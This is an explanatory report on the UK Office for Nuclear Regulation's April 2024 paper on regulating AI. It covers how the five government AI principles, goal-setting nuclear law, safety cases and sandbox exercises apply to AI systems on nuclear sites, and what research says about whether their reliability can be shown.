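# The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2024 paper on regulating artificial intelligence

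## What ministers asked for and how Britain regulates nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the public body that regulates safety and security at nuclear sites in Great Britain. In April 2024 it published a sixteen-page policy document, *ONR's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (the April 2024 paper). ONR (2024) argued that Britain's nuclear rules already cover artificial intelligence, because they set goals for site operators and apply the same tests to whatever technology operators use to meet them. ONR called itself "already well-aligned" with the government's AI principles that apply to its work, but accepted that it had more to do to keep up with the technology. In its news item announcing the paper, ONR claimed alignment with all five principles. At that time nobody in the civil nuclear sector was using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function,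 so ONR was claiming to be ready for future uses of this kind.

### The white paper and its five principles

The five principles come from the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, presented to Parliament in March 2023. The government decided against creating a regulator for AI. A new cross-sector body, it argued, would bring "complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with regulators who already knew their industries. Those regulators would apply the principles instead, each within its own remit and under the laws it already enforced:

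- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the organisations responsible should keep assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when and why an AI system is in use and be able to follow how it reaches decisions, to a degree that matches the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not erode legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in markets.
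- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility at every stage.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The government described AI by two properties instead of defining it in law. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn from data and find patterns that people often cannot see, and autonomous, meaning some of them make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. Together, these properties make a system's outputs hard to explain, predict or control, and make it hard to assign responsibility for them.

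Under the white paper, regulators assess particular uses of AI rather than assigning a risk level to a whole technology or sector. In an example close to ONR's work, the government says AI that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly low risk, even in critical infrastructure. Regulators had told the government that risk assessments should also consider what is lost by not using AI where it could help.

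None of this had legal force. Ministers expected to legislate when parliamentary time allowed, giving regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without one.

### The request of early 2024

People who responded to the white paper wanted to know what regulators would do with the principles. In February 2024 ministers therefore wrote to a group of regulators, asking each to publish an update on its strategic approach to AI by 30 April. The UK government's *Request for regulators to publish an update* (2024) states that the aim was greater transparency.

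The letter to ONR went to its Chief Nuclear Inspector from Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Mel Stride, then Secretary of State for Work and Pensions. The Department for Work and Pensions shares responsibility for ONR's governing law with the energy department, as the UK government explains in its annual report on the nuclear part of the Energy Act 2013.

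The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) gives the official list of what each regulator was to include:

- the steps it was taking to meet the expectations in the white paper;
- an analysis of the risks from AI in the sectors and activities it regulates, and its response to them;
- its present capability to deal with AI, compared with what it thought it needed, and its plans for getting the right structures and skills;
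- its plans for the next 12 months.

The letters asked for more detail. Donelan and Chalk wrote to the Legal Services Board on 1 February (*Letter from DSIT and MoJ Secretaries of State*, 2024) and attached an annex of suggested contents. The annex invited the Board to quantify its capability where possible: how many people worked fully or partly on AI, what budget they had, and which skills the Board required. It also covered guidance issued or planned, overlaps with other regulators, and "concrete examples" of steps already taken. Donelan and Badenoch sent the same annex to the Competition and Markets Authority on 14 February (*Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, 2024). ONR very probably received it too, since two such different bodies were sent identical lists.

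The annex was optional. In both letters, ministers told the regulator that it was best placed to decide the form and content of its update, so a regulator could leave out its headcount without breaking any rule. ONR described the request more narrowly than the official list does. In its April 2024 paper, it wrote that it had been asked how its regulatory approach "aligns with the five principles", but did not mention a sector risk analysis or a comparison of the skills it had with those it needed.

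On 1 May the UK government listed updates from 13 regulators, including ONR. Ministers made a firmer request in January 2026. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. They chose sectors where they thought AI had the most potential. They did not ask ONR, but they did ask the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most other workplaces.

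### ONR's remit and powers

Parliament established ONR through the Energy Act 2013, and ONR took over as the statutory regulator in 2014. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists its five purposes. Nuclear safety is the largest. The others are nuclear site health and safety, which concerns ordinary workplace hazards; nuclear security; nuclear safeguards, the accounting and checks that guard against civil nuclear material being diverted into weapons; and the safe transport of radioactive material. The April 2024 paper covers all five. The sites ONR regulates include working and closed power stations, the Sellafield waste and clean-up site in Cumbria, submarine yards, and the warhead factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield.

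A company must hold a nuclear site licence from ONR before it installs or operates a reactor, which in practice means before it places the first structural concrete that matters to nuclear safety. ONR grants the licence only if it is satisfied that the applicant has the organisation and arrangements to manage safety on the site. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, every licence carries 36 conditions on matters from construction and procurement to operation.

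Once a site is licensed, ONR can require the operator to get permission for particular steps. It sets "hold points", at which work stops until the operator has met ONR's criteria. Inspectors also check compliance on site and assess the operator's documents. If they find a failing, ONR can take enforcement action and can prosecute. There is no separate licence for AI. Inspectors consider an AI system that affects safety as part of the operator's argument that its work is safe, as they would a pump or a control panel.

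### Goal-setting law, the safety case and ALARP

That argument matters so much because the main legal duties ONR enforces are goal-setting. They state what the dutyholder (an organisation with legal duties for nuclear safety or security, such as a site operator) must achieve, and leave it to choose and justify the method. Nuclear sites are also subject to some prescriptive rules, which fix a number or a procedure, such as the limits on the radiation dose an individual may receive.

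The main goal comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks to their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and inspectors usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, explains how to apply it. The dutyholder compares the risk that a further safety measure would remove with the money, time or trouble the measure would take. It may decline the measure only if this burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater than it. ONR takes no account of whether the company can afford the measure. Cost-benefit analysis can help, but the judgement is mainly qualitative and depends on what more the dutyholder could do and whether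 there is good reason not to do it.

For familiar hazards, dutyholders do not have to argue from scratch that their controls are sufficient, because ONR accepts "relevant good practice", meaning controls that typically reduce the risk far enough in similar circumstances. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards and, last, the unwritten practice of an industry. Dutyholders can do something else if it reduces the risk by an equivalent amount. For a novel technology, such as AI in a safety role, existing good practice is usually only a starting point, and ONR expects a more detailed demonstration that the risk is low enough.

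The dutyholder sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. Condition 23 of the site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the case must identify the limits within which the operation stays safe. Inspectors judge it against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR has benchmarked against international standards. The Security Assessment Principles do the same job for security. ONR writes both sets for its inspectors but publishes them, so dutyholders can see in advance how inspectors will judge their submissions.

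ONR prefers dutyholders to eliminate a hazard rather than reduce it, and to reduce it rather than control it. For example, an operator might want a hydraulic lifting machine in a building that holds radioactive material, where the usual hydraulic fluid is flammable. The operator would first look for a non-flammable fluid, which is the guide's own example of elimination. If one exists, a somewhat higher price would not justify rejecting it, but the operator might have a better case if the fluid wears out the machine's seals and makes a dropped load more likely. It could then argue for keeping the flammable fluid, holding less of it, and fitting automatic fire suppression before relying on instructions to staff. It would also have to consider what happens if the suppression goes off by mistake. The law doesn't specify which fluid to use, so the operator sets out its reasoning in the safety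 case, and an inspector may well disagree with it.

This freedom creates uncertainty about how much proof is enough. The energy department drew up the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) with the defence ministry, the industry and its regulators. Industry representatives said that it can be hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that this doubt sometimes leads to disproportionately conservative decisions. In a steer that accompanied the guidance, the Prime Minister told regulators and companies to record the judgement and move on where further mitigation offers only marginal benefit.

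ONR presented the regime in 2024 as supportive of innovation, but ministers have since undertaken to speed it up. In March 2026 they accepted a review's finding that the system of nuclear regulation and delivery is "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", according to their statement on Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). In the *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (2026), the UK government promises to implement its measures by December 2027.

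### What ONR had told the government in 2023

ONR had defended its existing powers well before ministers wrote to it. Rachel Grant (2023) answered the white paper consultation for ONR that July in *ONR Consultation Response*. The government had asked whether a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. ONR said it would not, because its non-prescriptive framework, together with the Regulators' Code and the Growth Duty, already gave it a "strong mandate" to regulate innovative technologies, including AI. It suggested that the government review those existing duties instead.

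That answer depends mostly on the framework, because neither the Regulators' Code nor the Growth Duty was written to help an inspector judge whether an AI system is safe enough. The Code covers how regulators deal with businesses, and the Duty requires them to have regard to economic growth.

Grant was franker about practical obstacles. ONR said that one of the biggest challenges in developing good practice for technologies such as AI was access to suitably qualified and experienced people, and it supported a team of AI experts that regulators could share. It thought AI standards might help in future but were "not sufficiently developed at present". The few that existed did not cover the practical deployment of AI in safety systems. These gaps are substantial because the regime relies on relevant good practice.

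ONR answered only the questions it felt related to its regulatory experience and left many blank. It did not say whether the five principles would cover the risks of AI or what they lacked. It also left unanswered the questions on legal responsibility and on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

ONR kept the same position in its April 2024 paper. It still held AI to the same regulatory principles as any other technology, and it again endorsed, in nearly the same words, the idea that regulation can enable responsible innovation. It did not mention the statutory duty it had earlier objected to. Mostly, the emphasis changed. ONR described a team of specialist inspectors focused on AI and promised to build up its skills, but it no longer mentioned the shortage of qualified people or called the standards immature. This time it also responded to each of the five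 principles.

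## How the paper applies the five principles to AI on nuclear sites

### The same tests for every technology

ONR calls its regime technology-neutral, meaning that it holds AI to the same tests as anything else on a site. A dutyholder may use AI if it can justify doing so, and ONR needs no new power to accept or refuse the justification. Under the UK government's earlier guidance, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (February 2024), parts of the advice might not apply to regulators with a "technology agnostic" approach, as long as they were satisfied that their framework covered AI adequately.

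The legal duty is technology-neutral, but the guidance beneath it is less so, because the same tests can require different evidence for different technologies. ONR already has a separate assessment principle for software because computer systems are usually too complex for the traditional ways of estimating reliability. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains this principle to inspectors. Another principle requires dutyholders to account for a system's novelty when deciding how much reliability to claim for it. A dutyholder therefore has to provide more evidence for an AI system than for a well-understood relay doing the same job.

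ONR's approach is "pro-innovation" in that ONR talks to dutyholders early and tells them it is open to new methods. The tests stay the same, and ONR does not offer to accept weaker evidence. ONR worries that people in the industry have "preconceived ideas" about what a regulator will refuse, and so rule out methods before asking. An engineer who assumes that an inspector will reject a machine-learning tool keeps the old method, even where the new one would be safer. ONR thinks AI could improve safety, for example by allowing robots to survey contaminated buildings instead of people, or by finding early signs of trouble in plant data.

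ONR gave no example of a dutyholder dropping a method for this reason, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. Industry representatives later raised a slightly different problem when they expressed doubt about how much evidence is enough. Talking to ONR early can correct a wrong guess about what it will refuse, but it helps less when the inspector doesn't yet know the answer either, which may well be the case for AI in a safety role.

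### Why safety and transparency go together

ONR covers the principle of safety, security and robustness and the principle of transparency and explainability under one heading, because it considers transparency and explainability "prerequisites for credible claims" about safety and security. An operator that cannot explain how a system behaves cannot support the claim that the system is safe. This approach makes sense for a regulator that does much of its work by examining safety cases.

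But the merger also narrows what transparency means. In the white paper, the UK government wanted people directly affected by an AI system to have enough information about it to enforce their rights. ONR writes only about what dutyholders must explain to support their safety and security claims, and doesn't discuss whether a worker should know that software picked them for a task. The UK government had also asked regulators whether some forms of transparency could make security worse. ONR doesn't address this, although it is an obvious question for a nuclear site.

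ONR's main rule is that the more significant the safety or security claim a dutyholder makes for an AI system, the more explainable the system must be. Where AI runs in parallel with conventional measures that can control the risk alone, ONR asks the dutyholder to show only that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad outcome. Showing this explains little about the AI itself, because the argument concerns the effects of a failure. Where AI performs a critical function, the level of explainability is "correspondingly higher", but ONR doesn't specify how high or what kind of explanation would be enough.

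In the white paper, the UK government also took into account what is achievable given the state of the art, but ONR's rule makes no such allowance. Read strictly, it means that a dutyholder cannot use a model for a critical function if nobody can yet explain the model well enough for that function.

ONR also expects dutyholders to apply the safety concepts they already use, including the hierarchy of control (eliminating a hazard before trying to manage it), defence in depth and independent backup systems.

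### An invented example: predicting pump wear

The following invented example illustrates ONR's rules. Suppose a site has a pump that circulates cooling water, and its bearings slowly wear out. A conventional alarm sounds when vibration passes a fixed level. The operator adds a machine-learning model that uses vibration, temperature and motor current to predict, some weeks ahead, when the bearings will need replacing.

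While the alarm stays in place, the operator can base its safety case on the alarm rather than the model. It then has to show that a wrong prediction cannot cause harm. If the model misses the wear, the alarm must still leave staff enough time to act. If the model predicts wear that isn't there, staff may stop a healthy pump, so the operator has to show that the site can manage without it while it is stopped.

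Defence in depth works here only if the two layers, the model and the alarm, are independent. If they share a vibration sensor, a fault in that sensor can make both fail. If the model can change the alarm's settings, it could stop the alarm from sounding. Once the operator has dealt with these points, it does not have to explain how the model reaches its predictions.

The operator could still come to rely on the model without meaning to. After a good year, the maintenance manager may be tempted to inspect the bearings less often. If the alarm alone can't justify the longer interval, the operator depends on the model for safety, even if the safety case states otherwise, and must give ONR a fuller explanation.

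If the operator wants to remove the alarm and rely on the model to warn staff, the model carries the safety claim itself. ONR's guide to computer-based systems gives some idea of what a "correspondingly higher" standard would involve. Unless the operator can justify a better figure, it should claim no better than about three failures in every ten demands (occasions on which the system has to act). Even with a strong justification, ONR thinks the best figure anyone can now defend for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands.

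The operator needs two kinds of evidence to justify a better figure. The first, which ONR calls "production excellence", shows that the makers followed good practice from the first specification to the tests on site. The second, "independent confidence building", comes from people with no tie to the supplier, who examine the finished software, preferably by different methods from the supplier's. These independent checks normally include analysis of the source code, which would probably reveal little about a neural network because most of its behaviour depends on numbers learned from data.

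Testing can support the claim with a number. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is no worse than one in 10,000, the operator needs enough tests that a system with exactly that failure rate would pass them all only 1% of the time. Solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.01 gives about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is ONR's figure. A weaker claim, of no more than one failure per 100 demands, would need about 460 at the same confidence level.

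Even 460 tests is a lot for this pump, because each must be a realistic episode of bearing wear, drawn from the mix of conditions the pump runs in. A well-run site may have records of only a dozen such episodes. The operator could produce more on a test rig or in a simulation, but it would have to show that they resemble real wear. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a similar shortage of images of faulty welds, because good manufacturing leaves few defects to train a model on. The operator may also have to repeat some or all of the tests after retraining the model.

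Removing the alarm also removes a layer of defence in depth, so the operator must show that the remaining layers, perhaps a standby pump and a device that shuts the plant down when the flow drops, are sufficient. Where the functions most important to safety need several different kinds of protection and one is computer-based, ONR expects at least one of the others to work without a computer. The operator also could not fill the gap by adding up the benefits of several weak models, because ONR tells inspectors to be wary of large claims that dutyholders build from many small ones.

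The ALARP test would also require the operator to argue that the burden of keeping the alarm is grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. That seems hard to argue, since the alarm is already there and probably costs little to keep, unless it causes trouble itself, for example by sounding so often that staff ignore it. More likely, the operator would follow the approach ONR described in 2026, starting with stricter controls and relaxing them once experience shows that it can safely do so. With a pump that rarely wears out, that experience would build up slowly.

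### Accountability when a supplier builds the system

ONR expects dutyholders to govern AI as they govern other systems, through self-assessment, internal oversight that is independent of the people doing the work, outside assessment and peer review. A dutyholder may pass some of this work to suppliers but remains legally accountable. If its governance is inadequate, ONR may conclude that it is failing to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, or that it is breaching its licence.

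The white paper's principle also covers the people who develop and supply AI. But the UK government accepted in its February guidance that some single-sector regulators may be able to hold only the organisation that uses the AI legally responsible. ONR's approach fits that description fairly well.

The rule matters in practice because a licensee must be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as being able to specify the work it buys, set suitable standards for it, supervise it and judge whether to accept the result. Anyone whose work may affect nuclear safety, including a supplier's staff overseas, must also be suitably qualified and experienced. An operator that bought the pump model would therefore need its own staff who understood it, and would have to satisfy itself that the supplier's data scientists were competent.

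But the supplier may treat the model and its training data as trade secrets. ONR has dealt with a similar problem in "smart" devices, which are sensors and controllers with built-in software whose makers often refuse to release the source code. ONR's answer depends on the safety class of the device, from class 1 for the most important to class 3 for the least:

- At class 3, an operator may be able to justify a device without seeing its code, if it does enough other work to build confidence, such as extra testing.
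- At class 2, it must first make every reasonably practicable attempt to get the code. If this fails, large-scale statistical testing may be an acceptable substitute.
- At class 1, ONR's example includes both code analysis and statistical testing, and ONR describes no way round a refusal.

This precedent is sensible, but it applies only partly to AI. ONR can be flexible about smart devices partly because they do relatively simple jobs. A model that learns from data is harder to judge from the outside, and without the training data the operator can't tell whether it included pumps like the operator's own. The operator can test the model on its own records, but these contain few examples.

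An operator in this position can insist on access before it signs the contract, or keep the alarm and claim very little for the model. Either way, the missing evidence counts against the operator, which protects the public but does less to make the supplier hand anything over. Suppliers have some duties of their own under section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, which covers anyone who designs, makes or supplies an article for use at work, but ONR didn't discuss them in the April 2024 paper. In its 2026 report, ONR recognised intellectual property as a possible obstacle and repeated that legal accountability stays with the dutyholder.

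### Contestability: routes that lead to ONR

The contestability principle is about challenging harmful AI decisions, and ONR answers it with four routes, all of which existed before AI became an issue:

- Industry professionals and others can raise concerns with ONR in the course of its regular work. The concern may be about a planned use of AI, exposure to a system already in use, or a site's failure to adopt AI. ONR investigates where appropriate and reports back.
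- Anyone can use ONR's whistleblowing process, anonymously if they wish, to report wrongdoing in a workplace on a matter that ONR regulates.
- People can complain about ONR itself, including about a regulatory judgement that relates to AI.
- Victims can ask for a review when ONR decides not to prosecute or stops a prosecution.

None of these routes gives a person the right to have an AI output reconsidered. Complaints and victims' reviews challenge ONR's own decisions. Whistleblowing requires wrongdoing, and a model can produce a harmful result without anyone having done wrong. Raising a concern comes closest. If a technician told ONR that software kept sending people into an area without enough warning, ONR could investigate and make the operator change its practice. ONR would then be enforcing the operator's duties, but the technician could not require anyone to reconsider a particular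 decision.

The UK government said that its framework would create no new rights or routes to redress. It expected regulators to clarify the existing routes, and ONR did so. The government also expected regulators to encourage the organisations they regulate to offer their own routes, but ONR's paper includes no such encouragement. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had pointed out in 2023 that the organisation using the AI should usually be the one to make it contestable.

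The UK government had asked regulators whether existing routes for contesting decisions and seeking redress suited AI, and whether affected people would know that AI had informed a decision. ONR answered neither question in its April 2024 paper. The year before, Grant had left blank a similar question about whether existing routes were adequate.

A formal right to contest an AI system's output may not matter greatly for much nuclear AI. An engineer who doubts the pump model needs the authority and the means to overrule it, and a good safety case would provide both. The right matters more when the output is about a person.

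### Fairness: what ONR left out

ONR accepts that AI can lead to unfair or discriminatory results in some fields, but it does not think AI that delivers nuclear safety or security functions in the civil sector can undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets. It does not explain why. The reasoning seems to be that these functions deal with plant and materials rather than people, and for the pump this is plainly right.

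Security is different because some of it is about staff, so AI used for security could discriminate against individuals. ONR's Security Assessment Principles cover personnel security controls as well as the protection of buildings and information. If a site used AI to help vet job applicants, a model trained on past decisions could mark people down for having lived abroad, and so disadvantage some nationalities. Software that flags unusual hours or movements to detect insider threats could pick out people whose religion or disability gives them a different routine. These examples are hypothetical, and ONR doesn't describe any site using AI in these ways.

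Radiation dose is a less clear case. According to ONR's guide, Condition 18 of the site licence requires arrangements for the radiological protection of all workers on site, including contractors. A program that assigned jobs to keep the total dose low could still give most of the high-dose work to contractors while keeping every individual below the legal limit. Whether ONR's statement covers this depends on whether sharing out dose counts as delivering a nuclear safety function, a term ONR doesn't define.

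The statement also leaves out defence sites, although ONR regulates several, and ordinary business uses such as recruitment for office jobs. Other bodies regulate much of what it omits. In the white paper, the UK government used a fictional recruitment company to show how the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office might issue joint guidance with employment regulators. ONR could have referred dutyholders to those two bodies, but its fairness section mentions neither.

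The government did not require every regulator to act on every principle, so ONR was free to conclude that fairness needed no new measures. ONR's case would have been stronger if it had said that the risk was low for AI that controls plant and had treated decisions about staff separately. It promised to keep monitoring the matter and to revisit its position if appropriate, but didn't say what would prompt a review.

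## Whether the existing rules and ONR's skills are enough

ONR could be ready for AI in three senses: the law covers it, inspectors have the skills to judge it, or methods exist to show that an AI system is safe enough. One can be true without the others. If the law allows AI in a reactor's protection system but nobody can produce convincing evidence that it works, even skilled inspectors will have to refuse it. In its April 2024 paper, ONR argued mostly about the law.

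### The research behind "fundamentally sound"

ONR's main evidence was *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, a report it commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard in 2021. ONR wrote that this research had found its approach to AI "fundamentally sound" and had suggested some enhancements, but the quoted phrase appears in neither the report's executive summary nor its conclusions. Adelard reviewed the Safety Assessment Principles and the guides beneath them for places where AI would cause difficulty. It concluded that the principles were strong, but that the guidance needed interpretation and "additional rationale" before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI.

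ONR's summary accurately reflects what Adelard wrote about the principles, but it is more favourable than Adelard was about the guidance. Inspectors need that guidance to assess a real system. For computer-based safety systems, ONR wants both production excellence and independent confidence building, and Adelard found three ways to read this demand. It could mean that each kind of evidence must be sufficient alone, that the independent checks only probe weak points in the maker's case, or that production excellence covers how the makers worked while the independent checks cover whether the product is fit for use. ONR's guidance gave too little of the reasoning behind these demands for Adelard to work out what an AI developer would have to show. Adelard thought better wording would solve only part of the problem, because theories and evidence were missing too.

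Adelard also found a "regulatory gap" on data. The principles did not discuss in detail how to manage training data, which largely determines what a model does.

ONR expects licensees to understand their systems, but it was also difficult to say what "understanding" means. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR proposed three levels. At the lowest, the operator knows how reliable the system is and how that was measured. At the middle level, the operator also knows what the training data covered, and so can tell when the model is working outside that range. At the highest, the operator can examine individual decisions step by step and get reasons for them, which Adelard thought most commercial products did not allow at the time. ONR's 2024 rule on explainability set no levels, though it could have used a scale like this. Language models can now write out their reasoning, but in 2026 Adelard still questioned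 whether this explains a decision or only makes it easier to trace.

Under the existing principles, designers of safety systems should avoid complexity, which also puts AI at a disadvantage. Adelard therefore thought an operator wanting to use AI would very probably have to show that a simpler system could not do the same job.

### Two sandboxes

ONR has also tested its rules in regulatory sandboxes, exercises in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before any formal application. It ran the first with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* (2023) describes two imagined uses of AI. One was analysing plant data to judge whether structures are still sound, and the other was controlling robot arms inside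 a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. Adelard drafted parts of a mock safety case for each use, and the participants looked for the evidence each case would need. They found it hard to show how reliable an AI system is, and recommended introducing AI in phases.

The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with money from a government fund for regulators' AI work. ONR brought in the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, along with four dutyholders and outside specialists such as the University of York. They held online workshops and then one-day meetings, where they tried to support three claims about each system: that its requirements are properly defined, that it meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them. They considered only models that do a single task, learn from labelled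 examples and stop learning before they are put into use.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C brought a system for reading radiographs of welds. One model looks for defects and another decides which of them need action. A radiographer then checks a sample of the decisions. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at 95% confidence. Detecting 29 defects in a row would be enough to show this, by the arithmetic used earlier for the pump, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A system that only just meets the target misses one actionable defect in ten. The developers also train and test the models without any images of normal welds, so these tests give little evidence of how often the system would raise a false alarm.

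Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions old reactor sites, put forward two uses of AI in handling radioactive waste. In one, a camera watches drops of sludge deform, and a model estimates how runny the sludge is and recommends how far staff should fill a container. The provisional aim is to characterise at least two in three drops correctly, although nobody had yet built the training set. In the other, a model picks out particular items from mixed waste and detects about 80% of them. The existing process combines inspection by eye with gamma checks and sends nothing to the wrong waste route. The companies want to match that record at higher speed.

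A separate gamma detector that uses no AI would check the radioactivity of the items the model picks out, which should catch harmless objects selected by mistake. But as ONR describes it, the check applies to items the model has identified, so it is unclear what would catch the fifth or so that the model misses. There is a large incentive to solve this, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Britain's older civil sites, estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million.

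ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing framework. It attached several caveats:

- The finding rests on limited information about two types of application and is not a formal regulatory position.
- Whether any of the systems can meet safety and environmental requirements depends on detailed design that the participants had not yet done.
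- A separate ONR team would assess any real application.
- The short timetable limited the topics and left less room for suppliers and other experts to take part.

A sceptic could reply that ONR was almost bound to reach this result. Goal-setting law doesn't specify technologies, so it rules out almost none in advance. The systems were also fairly easy cases, and ONR acknowledged that in some, other steps in the work would partly compensate if the AI failed. The Civil Aviation Authority, which already ran its own sandbox, had warned ONR in the first exercise to expect a high failure rate.

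ONR says goal-setting law works better for new technology than a rules-based regime, where legislation, standards and guidance often take time to mature. This is a real advantage, because Sellafield can try a camera on its sludge without waiting for a regulation to be amended. But dutyholders usually rely on established good practice, and ONR accepts that good practice for AI is still emerging. Britain therefore also has to wait for standards and guidance to mature, but later in the process, when an operator has to write its safety case. ONR's finding makes a hidden legal obstacle less likely, but it gives an operator little idea whether its own safety case will be accepted.

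### What ONR disclosed about its skills

Of the four items on the ministers' list, ONR covered its steps and plans at length but said less about risk. It gave more detail about how AI could help nuclear safety than about how it could cause harm in particular uses.

ONR described the inspectors in its AI team as "open-minded" but gave no headcount or budget. It also did not compare the skills it had with those it needed, although ministers had asked it to. These omissions are hard to excuse, because Grant had raised the difficulty of finding qualified people only nine months earlier.

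ONR's account of the second sandbox describes what inspectors learned, but not how many inspectors there are. The regulators reported that they understood AI better afterwards, and ONR planned to find further training before it has to assess real applications. It also wrote that the skills an operator needs to judge a supplier's AI are limited in the nuclear sector, so ONR may well be competing with the companies it regulates for the same few people.

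Sandboxes are one way to build these skills, but ONR has funded them with grants that regulators compete for. ONR acknowledges that relying on these grants can prevent it from running sandboxes when the industry needs them, and it is considering asking the industry to pay instead. Industry funding might be steadier, but ONR would then depend on the companies it regulates for part of its inspectors' training.

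### Sorting AI by autonomy, consequence and detectability

An inspector also needs some way to decide how much evidence to ask for. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), which offers a starting point, although they state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. The paper sorts AI on a grid. One axis is autonomy, from informing a person's decision to acting with little or no supervision. The other is how much a failure could affect safety or security, from hardly at all to significantly.

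Even when an AI failure could be serious, people have time to check the AI's output if a person makes the final decision. This is the case when an AI tool helps to design a safety system, and the main danger is an error that the checks miss. If the AI acts alone, as it might in controlling or protecting a reactor, people may have no time to check, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to deal with its failure.

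AI uses in the low-consequence half of the grid also need care. Lee and White imagine an AI system that increases risk without acting on any safety system. It recommends less maintenance on a turbine, so the turbine trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned, builds on the grid. One of its tables rates the risk from autonomy as low for AI that informs or advises, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. Adelard warns that advice can still be dangerous if it misleads operators about a critical decision. Its other table adds a question missing from the grid's axes, which is whether anyone would notice a failure:

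| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard calls a failure "undetectable" if conventional monitors would struggle to catch it, often because the output is plausible but wrong. The table leaves out how often failures happen because this may be very hard to estimate for AI.

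The weld-reading system can illustrate both schemes, although Adelard designed its tables for systems that control a plant, not inspection tools. A missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material, so for an important weld the system belongs in the high-consequence half of the grid. Its autonomy depends on how many films the radiographer reads. The AI only advises if the radiographer reads them all, but if the radiographer reads just a sample, the AI in effect makes the final decision on most welds.

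Sampling also makes failures hard to detect, because a wrongly cleared film looks like any other cleared film. Suppose 1,000 welds include 20 with actionable defects, and the system misses two, which just meets its target. A radiographer who rereads a random 5% of the cleared films has about a one in ten chance of seeing either. In Adelard's table this would be a medium risk if the weld's effect on safety is minor and a high risk if it is significant. Reading every film would reduce the risk but remove most of the saving.

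### What nobody can yet demonstrate

These schemes help an inspector decide how much evidence to ask for, but they do not supply that evidence. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. Adelard considers the obstacles practically impossible to overcome with present technology in all but the simplest applications.

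Its reasons come from how developers build these systems. Engineers normally check software against a full specification of what it should do. AI rarely has one, and if someone could specify the right answer for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. Engineers can also trace a fault in ordinary software to its cause and fix it. Developers usually correct an AI model by changing its data or retraining it, which can alter its behaviour on every other input and create new errors.

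Testing does not solve this problem. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict how the software behaves between them, but AI models sometimes fail far from any boundary. Many models also output a confidence figure with each answer. Adelard advises operators not to rely on these figures, because there is little evidence that they match the chance of the answer being right.

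The three regulators had reached a similar view in 2024. Lee and White wrote that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, and that standards for nuclear AI did not give enough assurance where the consequences were high. They thought standards were unlikely to be agreed soon. In April 2026, ONR summarised the newer research, saying that researchers had found no suitable way to assure safety and security where failure would have significant consequences.

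The same research reached much more positive conclusions about AI that works alongside other technology. ONR reports that operators could successfully use such combinations in a wide range of applications, and sees signs that good system design may make an adequate safety demonstration possible in some of them. An AI controller might adjust a process while a conventional device keeps it within safe limits. Most of the safety claim would then rest on the device, as it does with the pump's alarm. An operator may also be able to justify an imperfect AI system if it removes a larger risk, for example by keeping workers away from radiation.

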